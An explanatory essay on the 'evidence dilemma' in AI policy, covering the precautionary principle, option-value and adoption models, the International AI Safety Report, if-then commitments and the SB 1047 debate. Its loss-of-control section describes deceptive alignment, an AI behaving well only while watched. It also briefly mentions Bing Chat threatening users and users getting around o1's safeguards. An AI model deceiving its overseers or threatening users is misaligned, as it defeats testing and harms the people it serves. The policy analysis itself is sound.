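# The evidence dilemma: acting early on thin evidence or waiting on AI risk

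## Acting before the evidence is in: the debate before AI

The evidence dilemma is a choice policymakers face over general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. If they act against a risk while the evidence is thin, the measure may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The name comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, but regulators of chemicals, food and medicines had been arguing over the same choice for decades.

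Decisions made before the evidence is in can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a measure against a risk that turns out not to be real, or not to matter. A missed risk is a real one that nobody acted on in time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of missed risks to counter AI companies' calls for more proof.

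The two mistakes rarely cause equal losses. Page, an analyst of cancer-causing chemicals whose work the US National Academies discuss, argued that society should weigh the losses from each error against each other. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of C, a missed risk causes a loss of H, and the chance that the risk is real is p. Acting is the better bet when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is larger than C/(C + H). If the loss from a missed risk would be 99 times the loss from a needless measure, any probability above 1 percent is enough to justify acting. Deciding how much evidence is enough therefore requires estimating the loss from each mistake. But the calculation also requires knowing p, which is what people disagree about when the evidence is thin.

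### The precautionary principle

The best-known answer from environmental law is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty alone does not justify postponing action against serious harm. Its most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, in which governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This is the weak form of the principle, and it requires less than its reputation suggests. It rules out one excuse for delay but does not specify which measures to take, and the words "cost-effective" leave governments room to decide that a given measure isn't worth it.

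The strong form goes much further. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". If a few animal studies of a chemical are worrying but nothing is conclusive, the weak form allows a regulator to restrict it, while the strong form requires the regulator to keep it off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe.

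The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the most influential objection to the strong form. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts acting without certainty, as people do when they buy smoke alarms, but argues that precautions carry risks of their own. Banning a drug leaves some patients untreated, and closing a power plant means burning some other fuel. If a regulator must refuse every step that has not been proved safe, the principle rules out regulating, doing nothing and everything in between, so it "leads in no direction at all". Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more than gains they never had, trust nature more than they should, and worry about the hazards that come most easily to mind.

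Cured meat is a good test of the objection. By the late 1970s scientists had found that nitrites, which producers add to bacon and ham, react in the body to form compounds that cause cancer. But nitrites also suppress the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, so bacon could not be proved safe with or without them. Hansen and Tickner describe the US response in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and combine it with an additive that blocks the cancer-causing reaction. Within a year of the department starting its monitoring program, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the compounds. Officials achieved this by considering both risks, which is more or less what Sunstein recommends, and a rule about who bears the burden of proof would not have helped them.

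One reply to the objection is to narrow the principle so that it gives guidance, and Sunstein did much of this narrowing too. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) reserved extra precaution for harms that cannot be undone or that would be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gave three grounds for singling out catastrophes. First, people sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, even at a low probability. Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits come long after they have left office. Third, a risk with known odds is different from a danger to which nobody can assign odds.

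The narrower principle avoids paralysis because most courses of action do not threaten catastrophe, so it usually counts against only one of them. But for someone who believes that giving up a technology would also be catastrophic, it counts against both keeping the technology and giving it up, which is the paralysis Sunstein originally described.

### Control, knowledge and option value

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem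 was the dust from untarred roads.

Collingridge's problem differs from the evidence dilemma because it is about control. Good evidence doesn't prevent it, since everybody knows that cars kill people, but no large city could quickly do without them. The evidence dilemma can arise even when control is easy, as when a drug regulator that could withdraw a pill within days has to decide whether three odd case reports are reason enough. It also makes acting early risky, because the alarm may be false, whereas for Collingridge acting early is easy and the difficulty is knowing what to do. He advised people to prefer decisions that they can correct later.

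Economists had already found a way to value keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a model in which a planner can develop a piece of land now or wait. Development is permanent, and better information is on the way. They showed that even a planner with no dislike of risk should develop less than a simple comparison of average benefits suggests, because leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

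Suppose a dam is worth 20, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 30 or nothing, with even odds. The valley is worth 15 on average, so a planner who had to decide now should build the dam. But suppose the planner can wait a year to learn what the valley is worth, and the delay reduces the dam's value by 2. Half the time the planner keeps a valley worth 30, and half the time builds a dam worth 18, which averages 24, so waiting is better than building now. If the delay reduces the dam's value by 12 instead, waiting averages only 19, and the planner should build now.

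Option value can therefore support either early precaution or waiting. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, used it to argue that governments should take early precautions on climate change, or "act, then learn", because greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries and a government that waits for better science may lose the chance to respond. Yet Sunstein also grants that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since time only runs one way. If regulators delay an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody gets its oil during those years. Laws can also be hard to reverse. A company cannot recover what it spent complying with a rule that turned out to be pointless, and by then the rule may have defenders who make a living from it. Option value favors whichever step is easier to undo, which is sometimes to let the activity go ahead.

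### Counting false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle have long said that it produces many false alarms. When the European Environment Agency prepared *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of missed risks, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and got none they could use. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves.

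They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. That produced 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works. Then they checked each one against a strict definition. A regulator had to have taken real measures, so a decision to do more research didn't count, and later science had to show with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Their case list breaks down like this:

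| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| True false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three cases that really were false alarms were the warning label the US required on saccharin from 1977, the US's long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did not do the damage officials expected.

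The swine flu case is the most instructive about waiting. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died, and the virus resembled the strain behind the pandemic of 1918. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The epidemic never came. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. That plan had clear option value, but an option is worth little if nobody can use it fast enough, and officials judged that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in the pandemic of 1957 massive outbreaks began when people had received only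 about a quarter of the doses.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed risks, but their count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They started from complaints, so their list omits useless rules that no one wrote about and all the precautions that critics left alone. Without those, we can't work out what share of precautionary measures are mistakes. The 2001 volume, meanwhile, included its cases because they were missed risks. Since the two groups weren't drawn from the same pool, we can't learn much about how often regulators make either error by comparing their sizes.

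The count also depends on its definitions. The MMR vaccine scare was false and lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it isn't counted because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases could still prove to be real risks or false alarms. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier journal version of the count, Cox (2007) objected that the criteria classify uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements.

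Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, but their own cases are mixed. The swine flu mistake was obvious within a season. However, American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, and the saccharin label lasted until 2000. The count does show that people who had spent years collecting examples of needless regulation had very few that hold up, at least in health and the environment. None of the four cases involved a technology that was spreading through a whole economy.

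### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have built models of that situation with AI in mind, and two of these models lead to nearly opposite advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have badly harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Their example is schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they hurt learning.

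A planner in this model should let a sector switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss from being stuck)

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't go back. The loss includes the damage and the old technology's forgone output. All the caution in the model comes from irreversibility, because if η is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it is the better one.

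Waiting also provides information about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated chance of one, so the planner lets the less dangerous sectors adopt first and the others later. In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average if one is coming, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes around 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

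That last result looks backwards because a better technology is adopted later. It follows from the paper's assumption that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and from the fact that a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the gains keep growing. When damages are small enough that the technology is worth having anyway, faster growth instead speeds up adoption.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, responds to them directly and disputes their assumption about learning. Gans calls their version "lab learning" because the evidence comes in whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans's own model has two periods, and a harm can show up in the first only if people are using AI, so a planner who waits learns nothing. The more people use it, the more likely a real harm is to be discovered before the second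 period.

Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, the harm, if real, is 3 per period, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. With nothing to learn, the planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below one third. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then pull out, that limit rises to about 49 percent, because it's worth taking an expected loss now to find out whether the harm is real. (The 49 percent is calculated from the payoffs; Gans's manuscript gives a higher limit because its formula has a wrong sign.) For an optimist who puts the chance of harm at 25 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 35, the four combinations give these levels of use in the first period, assuming the lab catches a real harm 80 percent of the time.

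| | Only use reveals harm | Lab can reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption reversible | Optimist: full. Pessimist: full | Optimist: full. Pessimist: none |
| Adoption irreversible | Optimist: 78%. Pessimist: 46% | Optimist: none. Pessimist: none |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly belongs in the bottom right of the table. In the top left, even the pessimist should adopt AI fully. The bottom left is the strangest case, because the optimist should hold back somewhat while the pessimist should try some AI just to learn about it. Everyone in the table values safety equally, so the different answers come from beliefs about the odds, whether a society can back out, and where the evidence will come from.

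Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, though they say it might equally increase the risk. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and building materials, but thinks it works much less well where the harm depends on how people respond. Laboratory tests can't easily show, for example, what chatbots will do to students' motivation over several years.

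Gans also writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and leaves existential risk to others. This restriction matters a great deal, because with a harm of 100 instead of 3, the limit in the reversible case, where learning by use looks best, drops from 49 percent to just under 2 percent.

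## The International AI Safety Report names the dilemma, May 2024 to January 2025

Economists can start from an assumed chance of harm, but governments need an account of the evidence. In November 2023, countries met at Bletchley Park, in England, for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. They took inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, announced the full version on January 29, 2025, in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The 96 contributors included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

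The experts had full control of the content, but they recommended no policies. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the interim version, Bengio wrote that the report made no recommendations "as requested". The experts could therefore describe a choice between acting early and waiting, but they could not recommend either.

### From the interim report to the full one

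A group of 75 experts published the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in May 2024. The term "evidence dilemma" does not appear in its executive summary, but parts of the idea do. The experts listed the gap between the pace of technology and the pace of regulation among the factors that make many AI risks worse. They also left policymakers to judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" toward risks that remain ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 repeats that sentence nearly word for word and explains why the judgment is so hard.

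Some of the evidence had changed in those eight months. In May 2024 the experts found no strong evidence that existing AI systems could help people make biological weapons. By January they cited experiments in which a system sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access did, and one company had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from low to medium. The top score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 2 percent in October 2023 to 26 percent at the time of the interim report and 42 percent by January.

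The experts considered evidence published before December 5, 2024. Between that date and the report's launch, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a chair's note about them. o3 did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio, like many experts, had thought was out of reach. But Bengio had no evidence about o3's real-world effects and no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. Any government that wanted to respond to o3 in January 2025 had little evidence beyond the test scores, which measured the model's abilities and revealed very little about the harm it might cause.

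### The wording of January 2025

The report's key finding is that the dilemma arises from the "pace and unpredictability" of AI advances. Policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of systems about to arrive "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". Early measures may be "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting may "even make mitigation impossible".

A measure is unnecessary if the risk it targets turns out not to be real, but even a measure that targets a real risk may be ineffective because nobody understood the risk well enough to choose the right response. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Regulators can measure computing power early and easily, but the experts call it an unreliable proxy for risk.

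Open-weight models show how mitigation could become "impossible." Developers publish these models' central components, the weights, for anyone to download, and even the very large Llama 3.1 fits on a USB stick. If users later discover a dangerous ability, the developer can't recall the copies.

The executive summary describes the same dilemma but warns about waiting for "conclusive evidence", where the key finding warns about waiting for "stronger evidence". Most people would agree that a government shouldn't wait for conclusive evidence of a serious risk, but whether it should wait for somewhat stronger evidence is much harder to settle.

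### The argument from speed

The executive summary also gives the reasoning behind the dilemma, which has four steps:

1. AI capabilities can improve suddenly.
2. Risks that depend on those capabilities can therefore emerge in leaps.
3. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting, and the more preparation is worth.
4. While the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether the risk will emerge, or whether it already has.

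Step 3 is about lead time. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the harm comes six months after the first clear sign of danger. A government that starts work when it sees the sign will be a year late. Waiting is more dangerous when harm can arrive this quickly, but only if the risk is real. The speed of the potential harm doesn't show whether the risk is real, so step 4 leaves policymakers with a dilemma instead of a simple case for acting early.

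The move from step 1 to step 2 needs more support than it gets. An ability does harm only when people use it. They may start quickly, as they did with ChatGPT, which had over 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the experts note that anyone trying to make a biological weapon still needs substantial other resources and expertise, so a jump in the information a model can provide may change the risk much less.

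The report's example of a leap is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. This is good evidence that a harmful use can spread within about one school year once a capable tool is cheap and popular, but poor evidence about severe risks. A student needs little more than an account to cheat with AI. Cheating also consists of many small harms that teachers can respond to afterward, for instance by moving exams back into the classroom, so a late response is harmful but not disastrous. A severe risk might not produce small cases to learn from, which would make waiting worse. Alternatively, it might require so much besides a capable tool that it never emerges suddenly.

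*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives another reason to think delay is harmful. If an AI system connected to critical infrastructure fails, the damage can spread quickly to other systems. The harm from delay therefore often multiplies, while the burden of acting early, such as adding guardrails after worrying interim test results, often just adds up. For example, if a failure doubled in size every week, eight weeks of delay would make it 256 times as large, while eight weeks of guardrails would be eight times the burden of one week. How far this holds depends on how tightly the systems are connected. The harm from early action can also multiply if a rule holds back a technology whose benefits build on one another.

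### Loss of control

The experts apply the term "evidence dilemma" to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In January 2025 they agreed that existing systems were not capable of this, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it severe enough to deserve attention.

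With this risk, the evidence may be misleading as well as thin. A system could behave well only while people are watching, which is a form of deceptive alignment. The experts compare it to a dog that has been scolded for jumping on the sofa and now stays off it only when its owner is home. If AI systems did this, good test results would be weak evidence of safety, and a government waiting for a clear sign of danger might not get one in time. When the experts wrote, researchers had studied deceptive alignment mainly in artificial setups.

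The experts write that if progress is extremely rapid and deceptive alignment is common, waiting until the risk is clear "would not necessarily leave enough time" to prepare. They add that policymakers must weigh the cost of preparing and the chance that the risk never materializes. For them, preparing means doing technical safety research and building the capacity to test and govern AI. That is a much smaller step than banning new models, and a government that could test AI well would benefit even if loss of control never happened.

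### If-then commitments

Companies and governments were already working on two remedies that, in the experts' words, "may reduce this dilemma". One triggers specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explained triggered measures of this kind in detail, taking the name "if-then commitments" from another paper. The developer promises in advance that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Transformer, a publication on AI, also credits the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government. The AI company Anthropic published the first such policy in September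 2023. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

Karnofsky's main example of a "tripwire" is a model's ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) went on to propose six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

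People can support these commitments without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Someone who expects the ability soon will expect the safeguards soon, while a skeptic will expect to pay for some tests and little else. But they do have to agree that the tests will detect the ability in time. Karnofsky also thinks these commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents. Academic cheating, the experts' own example of a problem that grew quickly, fits that description.

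The ability has proved hard to detect. Ideally, testers would compare how well novices make and release a weapon with and without the model's help, but that experiment can't be run. Most testers have used easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't manage the real task, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a buffer by adding the safeguards when tests suggest that a tripwire is near.

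Anthropic ran into this problem with its own policy. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version that February, reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called this a "grey zone" and admitted overestimating how much the tests would reveal.

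Anthropic had switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 anyway, so the commitment worked to the extent that it got a company to act on incomplete evidence. But the same uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act too.

The third version also dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one reason the company gave was that crossing a threshold under the old rules could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, critics objected that a promise the company can rewrite at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky replied that the plan had always been for voluntary promises to lead to regulation. The 2024 paper supports this,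 since it warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low.

### Proof of safety before release

When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, an if-then commitment lets the developer go ahead until somebody finds the stated sign of danger. The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the model stays unreleased until the developer shows it is safe.

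One good reason for putting the burden there is that AI companies know much more about their systems than governments and outside researchers do, and often share little before release. A company that can't release a model without making its case has a reason to look for evidence and disclose it. But it also chooses which evidence to present, and the experts warn that economic incentives may bias what companies collect about their own systems.

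Engineers in aerospace, defense and railways write "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A general-purpose model has no single context, since the same model may give medical advice and search computer code for weaknesses. In January 2025 computer scientists could not guarantee that a model would never do a given thing, and tests before release missed many problems. Users found ways around the safeguards of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. If regulators had demanded a guarantee, they would have blocked every advanced model, but relying on the usual tests might have led them to approve dangerous ones.

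Developers can also combine the two remedies by using a tripwire to set when the burden of proof moves to them. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises this in the 2026 version, although it recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at a redefined threshold.

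### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better. Suppose a risk is real with probability p = 0.1 and would cause a loss of 100 if nobody acted. A safeguard costs 6 and would cut that loss to 20. Acting now costs 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 8 on average.

A government that waits pays nothing if the risk isn't real. If it is real, evidence arrives in time with probability q. The government then pays 6 for the safeguard and suffers the smaller loss of 20, which makes 26. Otherwise it suffers the full loss of 100. The average cost of waiting is

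0.1 × [26q + 100 × (1 − q)] = 10 − 7.4q

so waiting is cheaper only if q is above about 0.27. The answer changes a great deal with p:

| Chance the risk is real (p) | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | When waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 5 − 3.7q | Always |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 − 7.4q | q above about 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 30 − 22.2q | q above about 0.81 |

The argument from speed is in effect an argument that q is low. At p = 0.1, a low q can settle the matter in favor of acting. At p = 0.05, waiting is the better choice even if evidence never arrives in time, so someone who holds that estimate can accept the argument and still reasonably prefer to wait.

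Now suppose that p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. Waiting costs 8.52, slightly more than acting. A warning system that costs 0.5 and raises q to 0.6 reduces the total cost of waiting to 0.5 + 10 − 7.4 × 0.6 = 6.06, which is lower than the cost of acting now or of waiting without the system. This is the argument for if-then commitments, and it depends on the warning system being fairly good. If the system raised q only to 0.3, the total would be 8.28, and the government should act now.

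If the government requires proof of safety, it starts with the safeguard in place, at an average cost of 8, and removes it if the developer shows that the risk isn't real. If developers could show this in half the cases where there is no risk, the average cost would fall by 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7, to 5.3, plus the cost of the proof. If no useful evidence ever arrived, the average cost would stay at 8, compared with 10 if the government had waited for a sign of danger.

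The example treats p and q as known, but the experts' views on the probability of loss of control ranged from implausible to likely. In the table, raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.3 is enough to change the best choice from "always wait" to "act unless evidence is very likely to come in time".

The example also assumes that evidence is conclusive. A real warning system would sometimes give false alarms, and the government would then pay 6 for nothing. With the numbers above, the system would still be better than acting now if it gave false alarms in less than about 36 percent of the cases without a real risk. Anthropic's biology tests raise a different problem, because their results were inconclusive.

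Finally, the example has a single decision-maker who bears all the costs and losses. In practice, a developer pays for its safeguards, but other people may suffer much of the harm, and competitors may continue without safeguards. Karnofsky's 2024 paper allowed for such competition with "escape clauses", under which a developer may drop its commitment if a rival that doesn't follow it is close to building more capable models. The developer could then go ahead without the safeguard even if clear evidence of danger arrived in time.

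## The dispute over how much evidence to require, 2024 and 2025

A law, unlike voluntary promises, can hold every competitor to the same safeguards. In August 2024 California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and assess its risks before release, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a narrower bill that followed. SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, after a summer of argument over how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

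### The case for a high standard

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but insisted that any state law rest on "empirical evidence and science". He did not specify what evidence would be enough. Some of his objections would have applied even if the danger were certain, such as that the bill ignored small, specialized models that might be just as dangerous as large ones. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Bengio, who was already chairing the international report, also supported the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

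Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a fuller case in a letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but plenty that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. Lofgren also doubted that the bill would work, because it relied on tests and federal guidance that did not exist yet. This second objection is harder to answer, because even someone who is sure the risk is real should hesitate to make a company liable under a test that nobody has written.

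Industry groups questioned the risk itself. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the harms as "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. The absence of such attacks is weak evidence of safety, because the models of 2024 could give an attacker only limited help. There would have been no attacks whether or not the next models were going to be dangerous.

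After Wiener amended the bill, two prominent opponents, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), still rejected it for lack of an "evidentiary basis" and preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. But they supported its whistleblower protections and new public reporting requirements, the parts of the bill that would have revealed evidence.

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers proposed in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They worried that a major law against a poorly understood risk could do more harm than good. They also wanted early-warning systems and a "blueprint" that would set out in advance which policy responses should follow under which conditions, much like an if-then commitment.

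Weighing false alarms against missed risks gives their position some support. Suppose a missed risk would cause a loss of 100, and a needless law would cause a loss of 10 before lawmakers repealed it. Acting is then the better bet if the risk has more than about a 9 percent chance of being real. If lawmakers could not repeal the law and its loss grew to 50, that threshold would rise to about 33 percent. A law that is hard to undo therefore needs better evidence, though nothing close to proof. Bommasani and colleagues did not say how high their standard was or which laws counted as highly committal, so an opponent of almost any rule could cite them.

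They also asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Suppose a novice has a 10 in a million chance of making a biological weapon with a search engine and a 12 in a million chance with an AI model. The marginal risk is 2 in a million. Even a perfect rule for AI models would remove only that 2 in a million, while stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders could reduce the full 12. Measuring marginal risk therefore helps a government decide which policy to choose as well as whether to act.

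But the evidence dilemma is about upcoming models, which a measurement of today's models doesn't cover. The result also depends on the baseline. If every new model raises the novice's chance by 20 percent over the previous model, each release looks like a minor change, yet after ten releases the chance is about six times as high.

### Probabilities and resilience

These calculations require a probability, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a usable one for AI catastrophes. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the odds of a huge asteroid impact from the many small ones they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that human extinction by AI has no comparable record and no reliable theory, so forecasters have only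 their own judgment.

Those judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. If any chance above 1 percent is enough to justify acting, only the AI experts' median estimate would justify it.

Track records can't settle which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. Because such events almost never happen, the error hardly affects the forecaster's score. Detecting it reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take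 up AI forecasting.

They also object on political grounds that a democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers.

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against acting as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk, and it's hard to see how they can know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. A government that refuses to name a probability and doesn't act is still betting that the probability is low. Their argument works better against policies that make sense only if one particular estimate is right.

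The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls for resilience, meaning steps taken before any harm occurs that limit the damage when it does. It lists measures that should help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, better defenses against cyberattacks and legal protection for researchers. It rejects "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses or a ban on open-weight models. The paper argues that such limits would be nearly impossible to enforce and would leave society depending on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone.

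Building resilience is a way to act early while keeping the loss from a false alarm small. For example, hospitals benefit from better computer security even if no AI ever attacks them. Resilience is especially well suited to countering misuse, because an attacker with a dangerous recipe still needs materials and equipment, and a government can intervene at each point.

It suits loss of control less well. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that one group of their measures, which includes promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That's reasonable for a subsidy or a competition rule, but a government can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

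In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to build resilience. Doing so requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. They think governments should get better at this harder task. Until governments do, a policymaker who chooses resilience over restrictions may end up with neither.

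### The case against waiting for evidence

Casper and colleagues reject the assumption behind demands for more evidence, that evidence will accumulate fairly. They argue that companies disclose selectively, and give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it.

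Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can readily find and remove openly hostile statements about a group of people, but models trained to avoid such statements still show subtler biases. There is no record of a danger that has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers take the warnings less seriously.

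The companies that regulation would affect produce much of the research on AI and fund many of the academics who do the rest. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organizations by number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

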